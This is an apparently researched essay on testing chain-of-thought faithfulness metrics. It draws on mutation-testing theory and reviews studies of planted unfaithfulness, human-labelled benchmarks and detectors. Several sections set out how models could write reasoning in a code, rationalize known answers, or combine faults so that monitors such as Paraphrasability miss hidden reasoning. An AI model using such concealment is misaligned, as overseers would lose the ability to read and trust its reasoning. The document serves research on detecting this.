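Liu and colleagues gave each of their model organisms a single fault of their choosing. A model that nobody has tampered with could have several faults at once, and they may all differ from the planted ones. So a metric with a perfect record on single planted faults might miss a fault when a second one is present, or miss faults that arise naturally. Software testers have studied both problems for decades and use the word "coupling" for both.

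### Two claims called coupling

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex errors too. They called this the coupling effect. It saves a great deal of work, because a program with 1,000 mutants has 499,500 possible pairs to test.

A complex error can be a combination of artificial changes or a real mistake by a programmer. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017), in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, credit Jeff Offutt with separating the two cases. The mutation coupling effect is that tests good enough to catch single artificial changes also catch most combinations of them. The general coupling effect is that tests good enough to catch simple faults also catch most complex faults, whatever their origin. Evidence for the mutation coupling effect doesn't establish the general one. Okun, Black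 and Yesha (2004) use "fault coupling" for nearly the opposite, where tests catch faults separately but miss them in combination.

Offutt's experiments, published in 1992, supported the claim about combinations. Gopinath and colleagues report that, in work by Offutt and by Lipton's group, tests for single-change mutants killed up to 99% of all mutants with two changes and 99% of a sample with three. This is a high rate, but missing 1% of 499,500 pairs would still leave about 5,000 undetected.

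### When one fault hides another

A combination can escape the tests if one fault hides the effect of the other, which testers call masking. Take a program with two steps:

```
y = x + 2
return y * 3
```

One mutant changes the plus to a multiplication sign, and another changes the multiplication sign to a plus:

| Version | Result for x = 1 | Result for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | −3 |
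| First line changed to `y = x * 2` | 6 | −18 |
| Second line changed to `return y + 3` | 6 | 2 |
| Both lines changed | 5 | −3 |

A suite whose only test is x = −3 kills both single mutants but misses their combination. Any other whole number would expose it.

Gopinath and colleagues calculated how rare this should be. They treat a program as two functions, g followed by h. A fault in g sends a wrong value to h. A second fault, in h, masks the first only if it turns that wrong value into exactly the output that the correct program would have given. If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are n^m ways to write it. Fixing the output for one input leaves n^(m−1) of them, so if every faulty version of h is equally likely,

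chance of masking = n^(m−1) / n^m = 1/n

For a function that can return 1,000 different values, the chance is 0.1%. For a function that returns yes or no, it is 50%.

Some real mistakes are more likely than others, because programmers usually write something close to the right code. Gopinath and colleagues argue that this makes masking rarer still. The correct version of h turned the wrong value into an output that failed the test, and a slightly faulty version usually will too.

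The calculation also assumes that one can separate the two faults, one in g and the other in h. Gopinath and colleagues give a counterexample in which a line that should swap two values, `x, y = y, x`, becomes `x, y = x, y`. Either change alone would copy one value over the other, but together they leave both values where they were. Gopinath and colleagues count this as a new fault and exclude such cases from their hypothesis. The exclusion is mathematically reasonable, but a tester can't know in advance which faults will combine this way.

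They then tested the hypothesis on 25 open-source Java projects. They undid past changes to the code one at a time, kept those that made a current test fail, and combined them into 1,126 random pairs. More than 99% of the tests that detected the changes separately also detected the pair, so masking is rare among arbitrary pairs of faults. But two random changes to a large library often affect unrelated code and never interact, so masking may be more common among faults that affect the same computation. Gopinath and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which errors failed to reach the output in one in ten tests.

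### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

The general coupling effect needs evidence from real bugs. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and made about 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions. For each bug, they compared a test suite that missed it with the same suite plus one test that caught it. If the added test also killed a mutant that the original suite had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to that mutant. They found at least one such mutant for 73% of the bugs.

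Some of this coupling is almost automatic, because a test that runs new code will probably kill some mutants there whatever its purpose. The mutation score rose in 94% of the comparisons where the additional test ran new code, but in only 59% of those where it didn't. In the second group, the additional test killed an average of only two new mutants.

For the other 95 bugs, Just and colleagues looked for a reason:

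| Reason for the lack of coupling | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing mutation rule was too weak | 25 | A missing `return` statement |
| A useful rule was missing | 7 | A forgotten call that makes text safe to display on a web page |
| No obvious rule could produce a similar fault | 63 | A wrong algorithm |

Of the 63 bugs in the last row, 37 required the developers to change or replace an algorithm. Others were subtle. For example, one program checked whether either of two integers was zero by testing `u * v == 0`, which gives the wrong answer when neither is zero but their product is too large to store and overflows to zero. Changing one symbol at random is unlikely to produce a fault like that.

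The 73% is the share of bugs for which, within the existing test suite, only a test that caught the bug also killed the mutant. It is not a detection rate, because a different test written to kill the mutant could miss the bug. Just and colleagues partly addressed this using 35,141 automatically generated test suites. For 182 of 194 bugs, suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even when the scores counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

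### The dispute over test-suite size

A large test suite catches more bugs than a small one and also kills more mutants, so bug detection and mutation score can be correlated even if mutants are unrelated to bugs. If each test has an independent 2% chance of catching a certain bug, a suite of 10 tests catches it 18% of the time and a suite of 100 tests catches it 87% of the time.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, criticised Just and colleagues for not controlling for test suite size. When they drew random test suites of fixed sizes for large C and Java programs, the correlation between mutation score and bug detection became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs. Most of the mutants used to calculate a mutation score are therefore irrelevant to any particular bug, which would weaken the correlation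 even if a few mutants were excellent substitutes.

The same study found that the suites with the highest mutation scores did catch significantly more bugs than random suites of equal size. Mutants can be useful targets for someone improving a test suite, even if small differences in the score predict little about how many bugs a suite catches.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, reject Papadakis and colleagues' framing and argue that test set size is neither a confounder nor something an experimenter should set independently. Developers normally add tests to meet a goal rather than drawing a chosen number at random, and harder goals take more tests. Earlier research had found that large suites with low scores and small suites with high scores hardly occur in practice, so holding size fixed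 means studying suites that developers rarely build.

This objection is persuasive, but size still matters. Chen and colleagues built test suites for 231 bugs. Suites that killed a given share of mutants caught more bugs than suites that ran the same share of the code, but they were also much larger. A developer still wants to know whether mutants are better goals or merely require more tests. Chen and colleagues therefore propose comparing methods while accounting for size, without fixing it artificially. They also propose estimating, for each bug, how likely a suite that meets all its goals is to catch it.

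Faithfulness metrics have a similar problem, but the confounder is the threshold for flagging a trace rather than test suite size. A metric that flags more traces will detect more planted faults and more unplanted ones, even if the two kinds have nothing in common. A comparison of ten metrics could therefore show a strong correlation between the two detection rates simply because some metrics flag more traces than others. Setting each metric's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on controls would remove much of this effect.

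### How closely mutants match bugs

A mutant can be coupled to a bug without behaving much like it. Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter standard, calling a mutant strongly coupled to a bug if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. They produced 32,002 mutants by applying 31 mutation rules to the lines that developers had changed when fixing 144 Java bugs.

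Only 9.92% of the mutants met this standard, and 51.03% of the bugs had at least one mutant that did. The first figure depends heavily on the choice of rules, since one rule, which alters a function's return value, produced 18,679 of the mutants, or 58%. The second figure is more useful, because one good substitute for a bug may be enough. It doesn't conflict with Just and colleagues' higher figure of 73%, because they let a mutant differ from the bug in other ways.

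The largest study, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), examined almost 15 million mutants at Google, but its subject was developers' behavior. Google shows developers some of the surviving mutants when they submit code for review. As a file went through more of these reviews, developers wrote more tests for it, and fewer of its new mutants survived.

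To study coupling, Petrović and colleagues used a separate set of 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, the tests missed at least one mutant before the fix and caught it afterward. Developers who had seen that mutant might have written a test that exposed the bug. The 70% is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found, although Google's bugs came from four programming languages and a very different set of projects.

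The studies also roughly agree on the share of bugs that have no suitable mutation rule. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of the uncoupled bugs and found no suitable rule for 23. If that sample is typical, about 14% of all their bugs lack one, compared with about 18% for Just and colleagues. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps to check whether a programmer implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

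That limit could be serious for language models. A planted fault usually alters one aspect of a trace, such as its vocabulary or its topic. An unfaithful model might instead reach its answers by a different procedure from the one it describes, which is more like a wrong algorithm than a wrong symbol. Adding more planted faults of the same kind wouldn't help much. Petrović and colleagues found that when tests kill one mutant of a line of code, they usually kill most of that line's other mutants. Ten model organisms trained with ten different codebooks might likewise provide little more evidence than one.

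### Mutants of neural networks

For trained networks, the most direct evidence comes from Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. They collected 86 real faults in classifiers, such as a wrong loss function or mislabelled training data, along with a fixed version of each. They then made some mutants by changing the data or the training program and retraining, and others by editing an already trained network, for instance by shuffling weights or deleting a layer.

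Ahmed and colleagues normally trained every version five times. For each test input, let M be the share of runs in which the mutant gets the input wrong while the fixed model gets it right, and let F be the same share for the model with the real fault. They computed two measures over all the inputs:

coupling strength = Σ min(M, F) / Σ M

overlap = Σ min(M, F) / Σ max(M, F)

Here is an invented case with three inputs:

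| Input | Mutant (M) | Real fault (F) | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The coupling strength is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, because inputs that expose the mutant usually expose the real fault too. The overlap is only 1.0/2.2, or 0.45, because the real fault always causes a failure on the third input and the mutant never does.

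Mutants made before training resembled real faults more closely than mutants made by editing trained networks. Median coupling strength was above 0.5 for most rules applied before training and about 0.6 for the best, while the best rule for editing trained networks reached about 0.5. Median overlap was much lower, at about 0.15 to 0.25 for mutants made before training and under 0.20 for the others. The differences between the two approaches were statistically significant, but neither usually produced a close match to real faults.

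Coupling strength overstates how closely mutants resemble a real fault when that fault is severe. If the faulty model gets every input wrong in every run, F is always 1, and every mutant has a coupling strength of 1 however little it resembles the fault. Overlap doesn't have this weakness, so the low overlap figures better indicate how realistic the mutants are.

Someone planting unfaithfulness can similarly choose to fine-tune a model or edit its weights directly. The study is mild evidence for fine-tuning, since that lets a fault develop through training. But Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference only when a model gave a wrong answer, and a model can be unfaithful while getting every answer right. Each of their mutants also contained only one change, while many of the real faults combined several problems.

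### Two faults in one trace

Masking may be much more common in reasoning traces than in software. Suppose a model writes its reasoning in a code and relies on that code to reach its answer. Paraphrasing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.2, which gives a Paraphrasability of −0.88, compared with 0 for a healthy trace. If the model has also computed the answer before it starts writing, paraphrasing leaves the probability at 0.9, and Paraphrasability is 0. The metric then fails to detect the code, although the trace is just as hard to read.

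Necessity, which measures how much the answer's probability falls without the trace, may still detect the pair:

| Invented model | Probability after paraphrasing | Paraphrasability | Probability without the trace | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Writes in code | 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Knows the answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Writes in code and knows the answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

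The bottom two rows are identical. The low Necessity shows that something is wrong, but anyone relying on these two metrics would conclude that the model was rationalizing a known answer and would miss the code.

Necessity can also fail. It saturates when probabilities are close to 1, so a model with both faults can get a high score if it is almost certain of its answer with or without the trace. If paraphrasing makes no difference either, both metrics will make this model look nearly healthy.

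The code is arguably an equivalent mutant on these questions, where the model doesn't need it, but it could still do harm. The model might rely on the same code for harder questions whose answers it doesn't already know, and overseers most need a readable trace for those questions. The experimenter can detect the code by limiting the paraphrasing test to questions that the model usually gets wrong without a trace.

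Masking can also be partial. The average Paraphrasability is −0.44 if the model knows the answers to half the questions and relies on its code for the rest, and about −0.09 if it knows 90% of the answers. Partial masking could explain why the Paraphrasability signal faded as Liu and colleagues trained their encoded organism. If the organism was learning to solve the tasks without its trace, its Necessity should have fallen over the same checkpoints.

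Two faults can also create a problem that neither causes alone. *Debugging the Undebuggable* (2025), which models how bugs interact, includes this kind of synergy as well as masking. A model that solves problems internally but still writes correct steps doesn't mislead a reader about how to solve them. A model that writes about an unrelated topic and can't solve problems internally will get most answers wrong, so its fault is easy to notice. But a model that solves problems internally while writing about an unrelated topic gives right answers by reasoning that nobody can see.

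### Where the analogy breaks down

When there are many possible answers, masking can be far more common than Gopinath and colleagues' 1/n estimate seems to suggest, and the encoded model shows why. Let g be the part of the model that writes the trace and h the part that turns the trace into an answer. The code is a fault in g. Knowing the answer is a fault in h, and it masks every fault in g because it makes h ignore the trace.

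Such an h would be very rare if faults were random. With 4 possible answers and 10 possible traces, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to assign an answer to each trace, and only 4 of them give every trace the same answer. But training rewards right answers, so it can favour a second fault that restores the answer after the first has damaged the trace. Bugs in a program have no such tendency to compensate for each other.

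The idea of a simple fault is also hard to apply to a trained model. A mutation rule changes one symbol, and a tester can list every place where it applies. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and nobody has a list of basic faults that give rise to all other kinds of unfaithfulness. Without such a list, one can't say that a metric has caught all the simple faults, which is the starting assumption of the coupling effect.

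Separating the faults is difficult too. Two bugs in a program are often in different functions, so fixing one doesn't fix the other. But if an experimenter fine-tunes a model to write in code and then fine-tunes it again to ignore its trace, the second round may change the same weights and weaken the code. The model could end up with a new fault, as in the example of swapping two values, or with only the second fault.

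The coupling effect also depends on the assumption that programmers write nearly correct programs. *foundations of mutation analysis* (2014) explains that this lets testers disregard programs that look very different from the one they are testing. Nothing similar limits how far an unfaithful model can be from a faithful one. In the arithmetic experiments by Wang and colleagues, raising the step noise slightly past a threshold could turn a model that follows its written step into one that skips it, so a small change in the training data can produce a large change in behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues likewise warn that the classical hypotheses don't carry over directly to deep learning, partly because test results can vary between training runs.

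### Testing metrics on pairs of faults

Because the theory gives so little assurance about combined faults, an experimenter who cares about them has to plant them. The simplest design uses two faults and four models: a control, one model with each fault alone, and one with both. If a metric detects a fault alone but not in the combined model, the other fault has masked it.

Gopinath and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work by Wah, which found that trimming a test suite to a minimum increases the risk from masking. For n faults, Wah advised using n tests that each detect n − 1 of them, rather than one test per fault. Liu and colleagues instead wanted one metric, Paraphrasability, to respond only to the encoded organism. That makes a fault easier to identify but leaves no other metric to detect the code if Paraphrasability fails.

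Small arithmetic models would be a cheap place to start. Recall the chain 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96, with all arithmetic modulo 97. To plant a code, the experimenter could add 40 to the first number in every written step, so that 18−19 becomes 58−19 while the answer stays 96. To plant non-dependence, they could raise the step noise until the model ignores the step. If both faults take hold, the four models should behave like this:

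| Model | Step it writes | Answer if the step becomes 18−19 | Answer if the step becomes 40−19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18−19 | 96 | 21 |
| Code only | 58−19 | 56 | 78 |
| Skips the step | 18−19 | 96 | 96 |
| Code, and skips the step | 58−19 | 96 | 96 |

Replacing the coded step with the ordinary one, 18−19, works like a paraphrase. The model with only the code subtracts 40 from 18, which gives 75 modulo 97, and then answers 56. The model with both faults still answers 96, so this test misses its code. Changing the step to 40−19 misses it too. Comparing the written step with the correct one reveals the code in both models, because that check doesn't depend on the answer. A set of metrics that includes a check of the text itself is therefore less vulnerable to this kind of masking.

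Varying how often the model skips its step would show how much skipping is needed to mask the code. If the model skips the step on 90% of prompts, replacing the coded step should change only 10% of the answers, and a metric with a threshold of, say, 20% would miss the code.

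## Do results on planted faults carry over to open-ended reasoning?

A metric's score on planted faults is useful only if it predicts how well the metric detects unfaithfulness that nobody planted. To check this, an experimenter needs examples of such unfaithfulness that were identified without using the metric. The two main sources are contradictory answers and human labels.

Contradictory answers, such as yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", can be detected without a human judging the traces, but they don't show which of the two traces is misleading. Contradictions are also rare in some models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports rates of up to 13% in models then in commercial use, but 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. If the last figure is a share of question pairs, collecting 100 cases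 would take about 250,000 pairs.

### What the human labels record

The main source of human labels is FaithCoT-Bench, which Shen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. It has 100 questions each on logic, algebra and common misconceptions, and 78 on biomedicine, for a total of 378. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. Two experts labelled the reasoning traces and identified the steps at fault in the unfaithful ones.

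The experts were told to ignore whether the answer was right and to look for signs of two problems. In about 42% of the unfaithful traces, they thought the model had rationalized an answer it already had. In about 58%, they found breaks in the reasoning, such as gaps or contradictions. The most common sign was a skipped step.

All these signs are in the text, so a tidy derivation written to fit a hint would probably pass as faithful. The labels can also be hard to follow. In one trace, a model wrote that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concluded, correctly, that it was never an abbreviation. The experts marked the trace unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, but its published steps contain no obvious reversal. The high agreement between the experts is only limited reassurance, because it appears to have been measured after they discussed their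 disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle.

The labels also changed between versions. Angdembay and colleagues found that the paper counted 185 unfaithful traces with right answers, while the later public release had 107, even though it contained more traces overall. Until July 2026, the release's documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups without noticing.

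### How eleven detectors did

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods: two baselines (random guessing and perplexity), five tests that edit the trace or the options, two methods based on probabilities, and two judge models. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of unfaithful traces flagged.

A judge model had the highest F1 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The exception was Gemini on biomedicine, where removing steps scored 66.7 out of 100 and the better judge scored 42.5. These results favor judges, but Shen and colleagues' published judge prompt describes unfaithfulness in much the same terms as the experts' instructions. A judge prompted to look for the same visible signs as the experts has an advantage over a test that measures something else.

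Many of the other scores are worse than they look. If a share p of traces is unfaithful, a detector that flags every trace has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), assuming unfaithful traces count as the positives. On algebra, 26% of Qwen's traces were unfaithful, so this detector would score 41. Of the five editing tests, only mistake insertion scored higher, at 59.2, and the other four scored between 21 and 29.

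Mistake insertion did best on algebra, with an average F1 of 52 over the four models, compared with 40 to 46 on the other subjects. Shen and colleagues explain that each step in algebra depends closely on earlier ones, while an edit to a factual argument often changes a step that doesn't matter. The explanation is plausible, though logic questions also take several connected steps and had the lowest average. Either way, experimenters who plant faults in arithmetic are probably testing mistake insertion where it works best.

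### Unfaithful reasoning or just a wrong answer?

A metric can do well on these labels merely by predicting which answers are wrong. In the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) had wrong answers, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). Flagging every wrong answer therefore gives

AUROC = (1 + 0.69 − 0.29) / 2 = 0.70

On the 633 traces from Llama and Qwen for which every metric was available, the figure was 0.696, and no algorithmic metric scored higher. A faithfulness metric ought to beat this baseline, which isn't usable as a detector because it requires knowing the right answer.

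The concentration of unfaithfulness in wrong answers may arise partly because the experts could probably tell which answers were wrong. The concentration also depends on which version of the labels is used. With the counts in the original paper, the shares are 52% and 24%, and the same calculation gives 0.64.

Angdembay and colleagues then scored each metric separately on wrong and right answers, so that correctness could no longer help:

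| Signal | All answers | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step deletion, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Judge model, same 633 traces | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Judge model, all 1,303 traces | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On wrong answers, which contained most of the labelled unfaithfulness, no algorithmic metric was detectably better than chance at telling unfaithful reasoning from an honest mistake. The margins of error leave room for modest effects. Reversed step deletion, for instance, scored 0.530, with an interval that reached 0.598.

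The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, did better, though its score of 0.679 somewhat overstates its ability. Within each of the four models, it scored between 0.60 and 0.66 on wrong answers. By subject, it scored 0.880 on wrong algebra answers but between 0.604 and 0.636 on the other three subjects. Testing it only on algebra would have made it look far more reliable than it was elsewhere.

### Why step deletion pointed the wrong way

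An AUROC of 0.349 means that step deletion usually ranked an unfaithful trace as more faithful than a faithful one. Angdembay and colleagues think the metric measures how much the answer depends on the written steps, and that it depends on them less when a model can solve the problem again after losing a step.

The average scores fit this account. Faithful traces with right answers averaged 0.230, while the other three groups averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. The two groups with wrong answers differed by only 0.026. A model that reasoned faithfully to a wrong answer may not repeat its mistake when a step is missing, so its answer can depend on the text as much as a rationalized answer does.

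But the disagreement with the experts doesn't prove that the metric malfunctioned. If deleting a step changes the answer, the answer depended on the trace, which is what the metric is supposed to detect. The experts were looking for rationalization and gaps, which a trace can show even when the answer depends on its steps.

Angdembay and colleagues repeated the test with labels that didn't come from human readers. They compared genuine solutions with traces in which an unmentioned hint had changed the answer. Step deletion again tended to score the hint-induced traces as more faithful, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. However, the model had solved the problems in the genuine set without help, so it could be expected to recover from deletions. The metric also appears to have been computed with the question and the reasoning but not the hint. If so, the trace was the model's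 only source for the hinted answer, and a high dependence score was correct. Angdembay and colleagues accept that this test supports their account of coupling more than it independently shows that the metric is inversely related to faithfulness.

The result on planted hints carried over for this one metric, which failed in the same direction on the human-labelled traces. A researcher who had tested the metric on planted hints first would have had good reason not to use it as a faithfulness score.

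### Which planted faults resemble the labelled ones?

Angdembay and colleagues also tested transfer directly, using probes that read a model's activations at the end of a finished trace. They trained each probe on planted faults and tested it on the human-labelled traces. They believe this was the first test of planted unfaithfulness against human labels.

They compared the hint-induced traces with another kind of planted fault, instructed rationalizations, in which they gave the model the correct answer and told it to write convincing reasoning for it. They removed the hint or instruction before reading the activations. The rationalization prompt is close to the one Liu and colleagues used for their post-hoc organism.

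Both instructed and hint-induced rationalizations were easy to tell from genuine solutions. Angdembay and colleagues found that probes for instructed rationalizations beat chance in all seven models they tried, using 81 to 277 traces per model. They call this kind the easiest to detect, but on the two models where they tested both kinds, the probes for hint-induced rationalizations scored slightly higher (0.752 against 0.739 for Llama, and 0.835 against 0.809 for Qwen).

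The two kinds differed when they tried the probes on the human-labelled traces. These are AUROCs averaged over all the network's layers:

| Probe trained on | Tested on labelled traces with | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalizations | Wrong answers | 0.431 | Not reported |
| Instructed rationalizations | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced traces | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
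| Hint-induced traces | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 was distinguishable from chance. About 1.7% of 1,000 label shuffles did at least as well, and the result remained significant after correction for testing two models.

To check whether the probe had just learned to recognise hard problems, Angdembay and colleagues trained a second probe on the questions alone. It scored 0.646 on the planted traces but only 0.413 on the labelled ones. A classifier trained on the text of the traces also fell to chance, at 0.476. Neither question difficulty nor the wording the researchers measured seems to explain why the original probe transferred to the labelled traces.

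The transfer to wrong answers is odd because the hint-induced traces all end in right ones. Angdembay and colleagues offer the interpretation that in both cases the model's written reasoning didn't produce the answer it would have reached on its own, but they haven't identified what the probe detected.

The evidence for transfer is weak. It comes mainly from 144 labelled traces from Llama, and an AUROC of 0.616 is too low for a working detector. On only the 47 hinted problems that Llama failed repeatedly, the AUROC was similar, at 0.596, but no longer significant. Hints on logic questions reversed the pattern between models, with Qwen's probe transferring weakly, at 0.553, and Llama's not transferring. On right answers, the two kinds of planted fault gave equally poor results in Llama, where only 26 labelled traces were unfaithful.

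The failure of the instructed rationalizations is still a warning for anyone using similar model organisms. They were easy to produce, and probes detected them in every model, but this success didn't carry over to the labelled traces. The metrics used by Liu and colleagues may not have this problem, because a metric that edits a trace might respond to something a linear probe misses.

### Harder clues leave fewer hidden influences

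Most hints in these experiments are trivial to use. If the prompt says that a professor favours option A, a model can choose A without writing anything about the hint. In 2025, METR tested hints that a model has to work to understand.

METR gave three models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It kept the problems that a model failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so that a right answer after seeing a clue almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or code. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

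To test whether a model needed a trace to use a clue, METR showed it the clue alone and required an immediate answer, using up to 100 variations of each clue. If the model was right at most 1% of the time, METR classified the clue as requiring a trace. METR also checked that the model could reliably solve the clue when allowed to write a trace.

In 21,272 traces with clues that the model needed a trace to work out, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. Even in those three, the model might have solved the original problem instead.

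This standard is looser than the usual hint test's, since a trace can pass without saying where the numbers came from, as long as it shows the calculation. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used OpenAI's o3 to screen the traces and reviewed by hand only those that o3 flagged, so the count of three doesn't include any that o3 missed. To get enough cases, METR had to use an unusual prompt that strongly encouraged the models to use the clues.

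The result limits what an experimenter can learn from easy tasks. A metric that detects unmentioned trivial hints can detect influences that need no written reasoning. Such influences matter in practice, for example when a model flatters a user or favours some job applicants. But detecting them is little evidence of how well the metric would perform on a plan that the model has to work out in writing, where the model is more likely to reveal what it is doing.

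On harder tasks, three possible faults are far too few to measure a metric's sensitivity. The experimenter would have to train a model to hide complex reasoning, and METR calls for model organisms of this kind.

METR also built a detector that was given the problem and the trace but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It worked nearly as well on trivial clues, where the traces were often unfaithful. But the traces that used a clue came from problems the model couldn't solve, while the other traces came from problems it could. That difference may have helped the detector, and it wouldn't exist in ordinary use.

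### The best detector at home can be the worst elsewhere

Transfer can also fail between two sets of planted faults. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, trained six detectors and tested them on new subjects, models and languages. They produced 14,996 traces from 750 questions, using variations such as paraphrases, translations and inserted cues. These AUROCs show how the detectors did:

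| Detector uses | Same conditions | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to edits | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mentions of a cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Final-layer activations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| A mix of behaviour and activations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Activations over the whole trace (SIFT) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

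The detector with the highest score under the original conditions had the lowest score on new subjects. Across all six detectors, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.89, though six detectors are too few to establish a general rule.

Mohammad and colleagues also measured how often a detector gave a different verdict after a change that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as a paraphrase. They conclude that over 80% of this instability comes from random variation between training runs, and that changed conditions matter less. Their figures support this only for the attention-based detector, where random variation accounts for 82%. For the other five detectors it accounts for about 30% or less, so most of their instability comes from the changed conditions. The share is exactly 30% for four of these five, which is surprisingly uniform for separate measurements.

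The method is still useful. An experimenter can check whether the detector's verdict stays the same after a meaning-preserving paraphrase, without knowing whether the trace is faithful. Training the detector several times shows how much its verdicts vary by chance.

### The argument for transfer, premise by premise

Results on planted faults may carry over to open-ended reasoning because a metric responds to the relation between a trace and the model's computation, whether or not an experimenter caused that relation. If a planted fault and a natural one have the same mechanism, and nothing else relevant differs, a metric that detects the planted fault should also detect the natural one.

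The claim that a fault's cause makes no difference is reasonable only if planting has no side effects. Planting often changes a trace's style or length. For Llama's instructed rationalizations, a classifier using simple text features reached an AUROC of 0.64. A metric could detect those features in planted faults and find nothing similar in ordinary traces.

The hint-induced probe in Llama supports the claim of a shared mechanism, but the instructed probes count against it. Natural unfaithfulness may not have a single mechanism either. When Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on labelled traces with wrong answers and tested them on those with right answers, or the reverse, the scores were between 0.52 and 0.57, none distinguishable from chance. The samples were small, but a metric might need separate validation for each kind of trace. Software testers have a similar problem, because many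 real bugs don't resemble any mutant.

Even with a shared mechanism, open-ended reasoning differs from test tasks in ways that affect the metrics, most obviously in length. Suppose a judge checks each step and wrongly flags 10.4% of sound ones, as o4-mini did in Mittal and Arike's test. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a completely sound trace of n steps is 1 − 0.896ⁿ, which is 42% for five steps and 99.6% for 50. A false-alarm rate for whole traces, measured on short solutions, therefore can't simply be applied to long ones.

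METR's results suggest that models have more difficulty hiding reasoning that they need to write down, so their conclusions should less often be completely independent of the trace on long, hard tasks. An unmentioned preference or hint could still influence the conclusion, even when the trace is long.

Open-ended problems also tend to have several valid routes to an answer. In the arithmetic models, a changed step normally changes the answer if the model uses the step. A model writing a proof or diagnosing a fault in a program may notice the change, take another route and reach the same conclusion. Suppose it does so with probability r, and ignores its trace on a share m of problems. Then

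expected share of unchanged answers = m + (1 − m)r

In the arithmetic models r is about 1/97, so the result is close to m. If r is 0.5, a fully faithful model gives the same answer half the time, as would a model with m = 0.5 that cannot recover. Mohammad and colleagues prove more generally that if a faithful and an unfaithful model respond identically to every edit, no detector that uses only those responses can tell them apart. More edits of the same kind won't help, so the experimenter needs a control that can recover equally well, or another kind of evidence, such as what the model writes after the edit.

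Finally, completeness is harder to measure on open-ended tasks, and the labels for checking a completeness metric are less reliable. Mittal and Arike knew what was missing from a mathematics solution because they had deleted the steps themselves. Nobody has a complete list of the considerations that belong in a legal argument or a research plan, so two careful readers may disagree about whether an omitted one was essential. This matters because skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness in FaithCoT-Bench.

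Given these objections, transfer is still possible but has to be tested for each metric and kind of task. A test on short problems with only one route to the solution is weak evidence about long, open-ended ones.

### Test tasks expire

The results of a successful transfer test will also go out of date, because models increasingly solve problems without writing steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that lower perplexity (better text prediction) in a base model improves reasoning without a written trace, as do some architecture changes. The study uses this ability as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

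draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence for the link and calls on leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can do without a trace. The UK AI Security Institute has a related concern. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), its tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make them monitorable are weakening.

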